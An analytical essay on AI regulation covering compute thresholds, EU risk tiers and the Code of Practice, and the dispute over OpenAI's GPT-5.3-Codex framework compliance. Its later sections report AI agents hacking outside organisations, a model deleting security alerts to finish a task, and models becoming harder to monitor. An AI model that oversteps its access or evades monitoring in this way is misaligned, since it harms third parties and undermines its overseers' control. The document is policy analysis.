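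Outsiders have trouble verifying training compute because the leading companies rarely publish their figures. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS infers that SB 53 would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. That inference is doubtful, because a company's duties depend on the compute it actually used, whether or not Epoch can estimate it. Anthropic had no model among those three, yet in December 2025 it published a framework to comply with SB 53.

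Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued persuasively in 2024 that compute works best as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. The European system roughly follows this approach, because a provider or the Commission can use other evidence to correct the result. The American laws also leave the closer look to later assessments, but only for models above the compute threshold, so they cannot reach a dangerous model below it.

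### Capability with less training compute

Distillation is the clearest way for a capable model to fall below the compute threshold. A developer uses a large model, the teacher, to generate answers or explanations and trains a smaller model, the student, on them. Training a teacher with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations, while training a student with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of the teacher's output would take only 1.8 × 10^24.

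The first version of New York's RAISE Act applied to models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to a client alert on JD Supra. The final version has no such clause. CSIS thinks legislators probably realised that naming one technique would miss others. That is a fair criticism of the clause, but removing it leaves distilled models outside the law altogether. A student model trained from scratch does not look like a modification "of a preceding foundation model", so the operations used to train its teacher probably don't count toward its total in any of the three states.

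The operations used to generate synthetic data might count toward the threshold in Europe. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the teacher would use 2 × 10^25 operations to generate the 10 trillion tokens. If the developer generated the data itself, those operations alone would put the student over the European threshold.

Another difficulty is that reinforcement learning, which all four laws count, can add a lot of ability for little compute. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that an experimental version of R1, trained from the base model by reinforcement learning alone, had improved from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent on a difficult American mathematics competition. DeepSeek later put the additional training for R1 and the experimental version at 147,000 chip-hours, about 5 per cent of the roughly 2.8 million used for the base model.

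In the same experiment, DeepSeek had the model answer each question 64 times and took the most common answer, which raised the score from 71.0 to 86.7 per cent. No law counts these run-time operations, because they come after training. A customer with a large budget can therefore get better results from a model than its legal class suggests.

Even within one company, the model trained with more compute isn't always the better one. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because the company had concentrated on the later stages of training. OpenAI has published neither figure, and Epoch expected training compute to rise again with later models. But if the estimate is right, a compute threshold could exclude a developer's most capable model from the frontier category while still including an older one.

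General improvements in efficiency act more slowly but may matter more. In a 2024 study of language models, researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. If that rate continued, a result that took 10^26 operations when Biden signed his order would have taken about 4 × 10^24 three years later. Even with a halving time of fourteen months, it would have taken about 1.7 × 10^25.

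Training compute still matters. Companies can apply each of these techniques to large models too, so the best models will probably still be among those trained with the most compute. But a compute threshold can miss the models just behind them, since a model trained with less compute may soon do whatever worried legislators about the previous year's leading model.

### Do developers plan around the lines?

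There is good evidence that companies tried to influence the definitions before they became law. The amendments to SB 53 raised the revenue test and removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill. The committee's analysis attributes both changes to opposition concerns.

No public evidence shows that a developer has kept a training run just below 10^25 or 10^26 operations to avoid a law. R1 and the other efficient models aren't proof of this, because limited access to chips and the wish for an inexpensive product are enough to explain their low training compute. Secrecy about compute isn't proof either, since OpenAI declined to disclose the figure for GPT-4 in March 2023, before any of these thresholds existed.

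The incentive to stay below the compute threshold is probably weak in the American states. A company spending well over $100 million on a model would have to make it worse to avoid publishing documents, and the maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. European duties are heavier and fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, so a provider expecting to finish at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has more reason to stop early, though the Commission could still designate the model.

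Researchers already use California's compute threshold to describe the industry. California wrote SB 53's definition of a frontier developer to decide who must file reports, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses it to classify countries by whether they host one. Outside estimates put the compute used by Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada below the threshold, so the paper counts both countries as having no frontier developer.

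### Who can move the lines

| Law | Compute threshold | Who can change it | Regular review |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | No fixed date |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | The legislature | Department of Technology must advise every year, first by 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | The legislature | New office in the Department of Financial Services reports every year from 2028 |
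| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | The legislature | Emergency management agency reports every year from 2029 |

The European Commission has by far the strongest power. Under *Article 51*, as published on its website, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. These are measures the Commission adopts under authority from the main law. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, ordinarily have three months to block them.

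The Commission seems not to have used this power so far. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note in February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. Tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the following months. The consolidated text of 27 July, which includes that month's amendments to the Act, still sets the threshold at 10^25. The Act's rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

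An earlier draft of California's SB 53 gave the attorney general a similar power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. The final version only lets the Department of Technology advise, though the department must review each of the main definitions every year. In New York and Illinois, the annual reports need only include recommended changes "if any". The New York office can also write rules to implement the Act, but the provision granting that power doesn't mention the definitions, and a court would be unlikely to let the office replace a number in the statute. Unlike SB 315, another Illinois bill of February 2026, also called the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, would have required a state department to review the definitions specifically.

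Neither the 10^25 nor the 10^26 compute threshold appears to have changed since lawmakers adopted it. Almost all the provisions around them changed during drafting, including the cost tests, the revenue test and the distillation clause.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to cover only the leading models has to rise as training runs grow. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, most of which would be well behind the best. A threshold meant to cover every model that could help cause a catastrophe has to fall as developers learn to build equally capable models with less compute. The European Commission could raise its threshold and still designate dangerous models below it one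 by one, but an American legislature that raised its threshold would exclude those models entirely.

California has mostly chosen to make its definition track the most advanced models. The Department of Technology must recommend definitions that apply to models "at the frontier", and in its findings the legislature leaves smaller or older models to "additional legislation" if they become dangerous. The department must also prefer simple tests that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. It may propose a test based on capabilities, but developers can't run one before training, so these instructions favour keeping a compute threshold and changing its value.

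## Risk tiers in the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act classifies most AI by what people use it for, and only a few models by computing power. Commentators usually describe the categories as a pyramid with four tiers. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) puts social scoring by governments at the top, as an unacceptable risk that the Act bans. The next tier is high-risk AI in areas such as healthcare, transport and employment, followed by limited-risk AI such as chatbots, which must meet transparency rules, and minimal-risk AI, which has no extra rules.

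The risk pyramid is a teaching aid. The Act has no categories called "limited risk" or "minimal risk", and the pyramid leaves out the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

| Tier in the pyramid | Category in the Act | What puts AI there | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Prohibited practices (Article 5) | A list of banned uses | Ban |
| High | High-risk systems (Article 6) | Product-safety laws in Annex I or uses in Annex III | Safety, documentation and oversight duties |
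| Limited | "Certain AI systems" (Article 50) | Talking to people or generating content, for example | Disclosure and labelling |
| Minimal | None | Everything else | No specific duties |
| Not shown | General-purpose models | Ability to do many different tasks | Documentation and copyright duties |
| Not shown | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Training compute above 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Duties to assess and reduce large-scale risks |

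The Act's risk categories can overlap. A chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk and must also tell them that they are talking to a machine. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that one product can also involve two sets of rules. If a firm builds a recruitment tool on another company's general-purpose model, the firm has duties for the tool and the other company has duties for the model.

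The pyramid also obscures the fact that the Act classifies particular purposes within a sector as high-risk, rather than the whole sector. Software that diagnoses tumours is usually high-risk, but a hospital's appointment chatbot usually isn't.

Dhiman reports a common criticism of this approach, that a system's tier depends mainly on whether its purpose appears on a list and not on how likely or severe the harm would be. The Act itself defines risk as a combination of probability and severity. An advantage of the list is that a company can read it before writing any code, but it doesn't always make clear which tier a system belongs in. In 2023 appliedAI, a Munich initiative that helps companies adopt AI, applied the draft law to 106 business systems. In 40 per cent of cases, it could not tell whether the system was high-risk. Legislators later changed the text, partly to make the high-risk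 category narrower and clearer.

### Public and private ancestors

The nearest ancestor of the pyramid is a scheme that Germany's Data Ethics Commission published in October 2019. The federal government had appointed its sixteen members, who included academics, data protection officials and representatives of industry and consumers. They sorted algorithmic systems into five levels by their potential for harm:

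- Level 1, negligible: no special rules.
- Level 2, some: duties such as transparency and a published risk assessment.
- Level 3, regular or significant: further measures, such as official approval before use.
- Level 4, serious: still closer control, such as a live connection through which regulators can monitor the system.
- Level 5, untenable: a complete or partial ban.

The European Commission mentioned this scheme in a February 2020 white paper but proposed a simpler division between high-risk AI and everything else. The German government asked for more risk levels. The April 2021 draft Act resembled the German scheme much more closely, with bans at the top and transparency duties in the middle.

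The Act mostly dropped the approval procedures that the German commission had proposed. Most companies with a high-risk system from Annex III check their own compliance. The commission also wanted to judge a system's potential for harm in its social setting, which would have been more accurate than using a list but much harder for companies to predict.

Public bodies wrote most of the categories for AI systems. Annex I refers to existing EU product-safety laws, and the definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's. Private influence is stronger in the rules for general-purpose models, which legislators added during the negotiations. The European Parliament wanted to regulate "foundation models", a term that Nannini and colleagues trace to Bommasani, then a researcher at Stanford University. The final Act uses "general-purpose AI model" for largely the same thing. AI companies had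 already written risk tiers for such models, and the EU's code of practice builds on them. Private standards bodies are also writing the technical detail for high-risk systems.

### A tool that ranks job applicants

Article 6 classifies an AI system as high-risk in two cases. In the first, the system is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside assessment under the laws in Annex I. In the second, the system's provider (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) intends it for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, credit, policing and migration.

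A tool that ranks 500 applications for a sales job so that a recruiter can phone the top twenty applicants is high-risk under the Act, because Annex III covers systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". Its provider must manage risks throughout the tool's life, check the training data for bias, keep technical records and logs, and design the tool so that a person can oversee it. The provider must also assess the tool against these requirements, declare that the tool complies, and register it in an EU database. For employment tools, the Act doesn't require an outside body to check the assessment.

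A provider can claim an exemption if its Annex III system poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence decisions. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing them unless a person reviews the result.
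- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The provider decides whether the exemption applies and doesn't need anyone's approval. It must write down its reasons before selling the system, register the system, and show the reasons to an authority that asks.

The ranking tool can't qualify for the exemption, because a system in Annex III that profiles people is always high-risk, and predicting how well someone will do a job counts as profiling under EU data protection law. But the company could instead sell a version that copies each applicant's employers, qualifications and dates into a spreadsheet, and could reasonably argue that this is a narrow procedural task. The recruiter could then sort the spreadsheet by years of experience and still call the first twenty people. The rejected applicants may notice no difference, although the provider would no longer have the high-risk duties.

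This may be an improvement, since the recruiter chose the criterion and can defend it. A less scrupulous provider might leave a hidden score in the product and describe it in the paperwork as a sorting aid. National authorities can re-examine a system, order the provider to comply and fine it for deliberate misclassification, but they have to find the system first. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed ending the duty to register systems that providers consider exempt, which would have made those systems harder to find, but Parliament and the Council kept the duty.

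Companies have also had to classify their systems with little official help. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on Article 6 by February 2026. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the guidelines were still in draft when the EU published its amendments to the Act in July.

### Risk tiers written by the companies

The Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It doesn't specify how much risk is too much. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, leaves most of that decision to the companies. Independent experts led the drafting, with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission's AI Office organised the process. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security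 chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

Each company that signs the safety chapter must write its own frontier AI framework, which the Code calls a Safety and Security Framework. For every systemic risk it identifies, the company must define tiers and decide which level of risk it will accept. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the tiers must be measurable and based on what models can do. The company must set its limit in advance, which makes it harder to relax the limit when a model is ready for release.

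METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a tier might look like. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote it from the point of view of an imaginary developer. A model reaches the example tier for cyberattacks when it can solve, with 50 per cent reliability, hacking challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. The developer must protect the model against theft by most attackers before building it, and check the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities.

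The Code prescribes none of those figures. Another developer with the same model could choose forty hours, or 80 per cent reliability, and reach the tier much later. Under METR's figures, a model that solved 45 per cent of the challenges would fall below the tier, although an attacker whose first attempt failed could often try again. The AI Office can question a developer's choice of figures, but the Code specifies no alternative.

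The Code requires at least one tier beyond what the company's models can already do, so a company can't define its top tier as its current product and declare that product acceptable. It has to describe a more dangerous model before it has one to sell, which is probably the best time to require that description.

Much of this wording resembles earlier voluntary promises. Anthropic published a framework with capability levels in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The Code uses the terms "systemic risk tiers" and acceptable risk instead, but the basic method is the same.

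The Code adds more to procedure than to method. Companies previously chose which dangers to track, and OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list in April 2025. The Code requires every signatory to assess four: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must estimate when their models will reach higher risk tiers and leave a margin for error. They must generally give independent evaluators access to a model, unless it is similar to one they have already shown to be safe. They must also send the AI Office their frameworks and a report on each model, and explain to it any change that weakens a commitment. Before the Code, a company could make such a change by editing a page on its website.

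### What signing does, and who refused

The Code is a voluntary safe harbour, and a company that doesn't sign must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. The Commission has said it will mainly check whether signatories follow the Code, and that other companies may receive more requests for information. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when setting a fine.

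This protection is weaker than the presumption that comes with a harmonised standard. The Commission could still find that a signatory had broken the Act. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026), Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the AI Office, writes that the Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If that is right, officials may use the Code to assess even companies that refuse to sign it.

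By August 2025 about two dozen companies had signed the Code of Practice, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Most of the others were small firms with no model close to the systemic-risk category. No large Chinese developer had signed.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty and contained measures going "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The complaint has some basis, because the Act requires companies to assess systemic risk but does not mention tiers, safety margins or forecasts. Defenders of the Code can answer that without some detail of this kind, no one could tell whether a company had met its general duty to assess risk.

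xAI signed only the Code's safety chapter. It called other parts of the Code harmful to innovation, especially the copyright rules. Google signed all three chapters but warned that they could expose trade secrets and slow the release of models in Europe. Companies may have found the safety chapter easier to accept because it leaves them in control of the tiers, whereas the copyright chapter limits the data they can collect for training.

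### Agents with many tools and purposes

An AI agent plans a task and carries it out with tools such as email, databases and web browsers, often without a person approving each step. Nannini and colleagues point out that "agent" is not a legal category in the Act. They think this is deliberate, because the Act's definition of an AI system is broad enough to cover agents and doesn't need revising for each new design.

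Working out which class an agent belongs to is difficult. Nannini and colleagues sort common agents into nine groups and match the agents' actions to the laws those actions trigger. An agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates and drafts rejection letters is high-risk. One that processes invoices usually isn't, but it becomes high-risk if it starts judging whether people are creditworthy. In their analysis, an agent's duties depend on the field it works in, what it does to the outside world and whose rights that affects.

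The use of an AI system can change from one request to the next. A company might sell an office assistant that can read email, edit files and manage calendars, with instructions that forbid its use in hiring. The Act defines intended purpose by the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation, so the assistant isn't high-risk. If a manager then tells it to pick the five best of 300 applicants and invite them to interviews, the employer changes the assistant's purpose and may take on the duties of a provider. Those duties include a conformity assessment, which the employer can't realistically carry out on somebody else's software.

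Responsibility is harder to assign if nobody chose the new purpose. The manager might only ask the assistant to clear a crowded inbox, and the assistant might answer the promising applicants and reject the rest. It would then have done what the Annex describes, although neither the provider nor the employer intended it to. A classification made before sale and based on intention doesn't fit this case well, for much the same reason that California struggled to classify Tesla's software.

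Agents that change with use create another problem. A hiring agent might remember which candidates a manager rejected and gradually adjust its rankings. The Act lets a provider plan for some changes in its original assessment, but a substantial unplanned change requires a new one. If the changes can't be traced, nobody can tell whether the original assessment is still valid. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable changes can't currently meet the Act's requirements. If they are right, the high-risk class effectively bans these agents, which legislators probably didn't intend. National authorities and courts have not yet tested the argument.

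The paper recommends starting with a complete inventory of what an agent can do, which systems and data it can reach, and whom it affects. That would help the office assistant's provider notice that the assistant can reach job applications, but it wouldn't help the provider decide which of a thousand possible uses to prepare for. In early 2026 the AI Office had published no guidance on agents, and its help desk described its thinking as preliminary. In November the Act's Advisory Forum, a body of outside representatives, was still discussing whether to make agents one of its topics, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

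### Who can revise the categories

| Part of the scheme | Who can change it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The bans and the eight areas in Annex III | Parliament and the Council | The Commission must propose a law first |
| Uses within those areas, exemption conditions and the compute threshold | The Commission, by delegated act | Parliament or the Council can object |
| The Code of Practice | The AI Office organises revisions with providers and experts | Companies can decline to sign |
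| A signatory's own risk tiers | The signatory | It must justify changes to the AI Office |
| Harmonised standards | CEN and CENELEC | They create a presumption only after the Commission publishes a reference |

The Commission can amend the high-risk list within limits. It can add a use that is at least as risky as those already listed, and remove one that no longer poses a significant risk. For example, it could add a new kind of workplace monitoring, but not AI agents as a class, because an agent isn't a use within any of the eight areas. It can also change the four exemption conditions if this doesn't reduce the overall level of protection.

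CEN and CENELEC are private associations of Europe's national standards bodies. They can't decide whether a recruitment tool is high-risk, but their standards will affect how much its provider must do to comply if it is. They are preparing separate standards on bias, data quality, risk management, cybersecurity and other duties. Nannini and colleagues report that only the standard on quality management had finished its public consultation by January 2026. The other main drafts were confidential, so a recruitment tool's maker could not read the draft rules on bias unless it had access to the committee's work. CEN and CENELEC decided to skip a final vote on six of the most delayed standards if the consultation vote was positive, and aimed to finish by the end of 2026.

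### The Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, is the first substantial revision of the Act. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that businesses were worried because they lacked the standards and guidance they needed.

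The Commission's draft tied the new start date to the readiness of the standards and other support, with December 2027 as the latest date for the uses in Annex III. That would have given the standards bodies some influence over when a public law took effect, because delays in their committees could have postponed the duties. Companies that wanted a later date, including any with employees on the committees, would have had a reason to let the work go slowly. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. The National Law Review reports that the rules for recruitment tools and other Annex III uses now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices apply from August 2028.

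The fixed dates created a different incentive, to launch before the rules apply. The high-risk rules generally don't cover a system that is already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless its provider later makes significant changes to its design. A company that launches its ranking tool in November 2027 can therefore avoid the duties until it significantly changes the design, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 has to comply from the first day.

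The amendments also added two bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, summarises them as covering AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, and systems that generate material depicting child sexual abuse. Neither ban was in the Commission's original proposal. Legislators added them after users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people around the beginning of the year. The bans required legislation because the Commission can't extend Article 5 by delegated act.

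The legislature moved fairly quickly, taking eight months from proposal to publication. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, and the text appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, which Garrigues, a Spanish law firm, called "the very last minute". But the approaching deadline put unusual pressure on everyone involved, and the most urgent change was a postponement, which is easier to draft than a new risk category.

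### Enforcement against model providers

The Omnibus didn't delay the rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025 and became enforceable a year later. According to the European Commission's help page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office can now demand information and access to models, require safeguards, have a model withdrawn from the market, and impose fines. The page also describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the Office's preferred first step and reports that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code.

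The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reported that the office asked some of the most advanced developers how they protect models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It asked more than thirty companies about copyright. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one, and can be fined if it ignores that too.

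Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

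Constantin describes lawyers who doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission has some basis for a wider reading, since its guidelines, which METR quotes, treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run and require risk assessment throughout. But that argument is weaker for a model that never goes on sale. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* (2026) notes that OpenAI attributed one of the breaches chiefly to an internal research model it had never released. If the exemption applies, a developer's most capable model could be outside these rules during the months when only the developer's staff and agents are using it.

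Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more detail, including how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By early December it had announced no fine, compulsory evaluation or withdrawal of a model under these rules. Four months is a short time for a case of this kind, so the absence of penalties doesn't yet show that the Office is reluctant to use its powers.

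The AI Office's capacity to check what companies tell it is a more immediate concern. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups argue that the most demanding duties depend on companies' declarations about matters such as training compute and test results. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported in June that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, with just over 40 in its safety unit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

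## Company risk tiers under California's SB 53 and the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

California also lets AI developers define their own risk tiers, but SB 53 is mandatory, unlike the EU's Code of Practice. Since 1 January 2026, every developer that meets the law's compute and revenue tests has had to publish its own frontier AI framework and follow it. Within six weeks, a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking its framework by launching a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company had promised.

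### A duty to follow one's own rules

The central provision of SB 53, in the copy published by AGORA, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards that follow from them, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The law sets no minimum for any of these. It provides only that a company's thresholds "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", so a company could set a single threshold, or one so high that none of its models would reach it for years.

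The law also forbids any "materially false or misleading statement" about how the company is following its framework, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. This exception doesn't extend to the duty to comply, so a company that honestly misreads its own framework may have a defence for a false statement about its compliance but not for failing to comply.

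A developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Unlike Texas, California gives the company no time to fix the problem first. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, so using a model for ninety days without a promised safeguard might be one violation or ninety. These rules apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of the company's annual revenue.

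Outsiders who suspect a violation must rely mainly on what the company publishes. With each new frontier model, a large developer must summarise its catastrophic risk assessments and the other steps it took to follow its framework. This summary can appear in a system card, the report that AI companies usually publish with a new model. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the full version for five years. Employees who work on the most serious risks can report violations to the attorney general, and the law protects them from retaliation.

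In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) encouraged California to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. The final law allows a federal substitute only for incident reports, so signing the Code doesn't excuse OpenAI from following its own framework in California.

### OpenAI's High and Critical tiers

The dispute concerned OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Its second version dates from April 2025, five months before SB 53 became law, and covers three "tracked categories" of capability, each with a High and a Critical tier.

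| Category | High | Safeguards at High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats | Security controls; protection against misuse before external release | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Security controls; protection against misuse; protection against misalignment; work on cyber defence | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
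| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Security controls | Fully automates AI research, or makes a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

Misalignment means a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a model at the High tier. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

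OpenAI sets a model's tier using human judgment as well as test scores. It runs automated tests with pass marks chosen in advance, and may follow them with closer study by experts. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, then makes a recommendation based on "holistic judgment". The chief executive or their appointee makes the final decision, which the board can reverse.

OpenAI keeps a separate list of "research categories" for capabilities it thinks it can't yet measure well enough to put in tiers. One is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, sufficient for something like a High-level cyberattack.

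OpenAI wrote its framework as an internal policy. It calls the safeguards in the table "guidelines" and the appendix that explains them "illustrative", and it doesn't define "large-scale" or "reasonably hardened". If staff can't tell whether the framework covers a particular model, the Safety Advisory Group decides. California's legislature relied on companies already having such policies, and noted in SB 53's findings that the major developers had made them an industry best practice. Companies didn't have to redraft their policies when the duty to comply with them took effect on 1 January 2026, and a judge might now have to decide what OpenAI's guidelines require.

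OpenAI's thresholds also don't match the harms the legislature was worried about. OpenAI designed its tiers around "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion of property would exceed the law's damage threshold but fall far below OpenAI's. OpenAI notes that its wider safety work also covers lesser harms.

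### What OpenAI promised about misalignment

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February, said the model was the first that the company was treating as High in cybersecurity. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's main hacking tests. In one, it had to break into simulated company networks, and it succeeded at least once in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model had reached High, but treated it as High because it couldn't rule that out.

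The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety promises, argued that a High rating in cybersecurity required safeguards against misalignment, which OpenAI did not appear to have put in place. OpenAI replied that its framework required those safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The company said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53."

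OpenAI had set out this reading in a note in the system card. It wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it would make its intended meaning clearer in future versions. The relevant passages are:

| Where it appears | Wording |
|---|---|
| Framework, description of the risk | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model able to bypass sandboxing or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of other risks |
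| Framework, list of safeguards | A High rating requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" before "large-scale internal deployment", with details in Appendix C.2 |
| System card | Safeguards are needed "when High cyber capability occurs 'in conjunction with' long-range autonomy" |

The framework uses the phrase "in conjunction with" to explain why a capable hacking model could be dangerous, but in the system card, OpenAI used it as a condition for the safeguards.

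The best argument for OpenAI's reading is that the framework calls its safeguards "risk-specific". Staff are supposed to identify how a harm could happen and then choose safeguards against it. If a model can escape OpenAI's control only when it has long-range autonomy as well as hacking skill, a model without that autonomy doesn't pose the risk the safeguard is meant to prevent.

The list of safeguards requires OpenAI to protect against misalignment only for "large-scale internal deployment". If the drafters had also wanted a condition on autonomy, they could have added it in the same line. The deployment condition was probably met, since OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* described the research team using Codex to monitor and debug the model's own training run. It also reported that many of the company's researchers and engineers felt Codex had fundamentally changed their jobs in two months.

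The framework's entry on long-range autonomy is harder to interpret. It calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has High capability in any tracked category. OpenAI could cite this as evidence that it was always concerned about the combination of High capability and long-range autonomy. But if the entry already covers every autonomous model with a High rating, the separate line under cybersecurity adds little, and courts usually prefer a reading that gives each provision some effect. OpenAI could answer that the entry lists only a "potential response" and that the cybersecurity line turned it into a firm commitment for one category.

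Appendix C.2, which the disputed line cites, offers a more convincing answer than either side's. It lists five claims that OpenAI can use to show that it has dealt with the risk from a misaligned model, one of which is that the model cannot act autonomously. A lack of autonomy is therefore a way to satisfy the requirement, whereas OpenAI treated it as a reason why the requirement didn't apply. This affects who benefits from uncertainty, because under the appendix OpenAI would support the claim with tests that "show the model cannot act autonomously" in the way its threat model describes, and would need some other safeguard if those tests were inconclusive.

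### How autonomous was the model?

OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy in these tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

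Other results in the system card suggest that the model could work alone for a long time. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in the simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one of those exercises, the model set off security alerts, found a key to the alert system, deleted the alerts and finished the task. A US government testing centre found that the model was still making new discoveries after tens of hours. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

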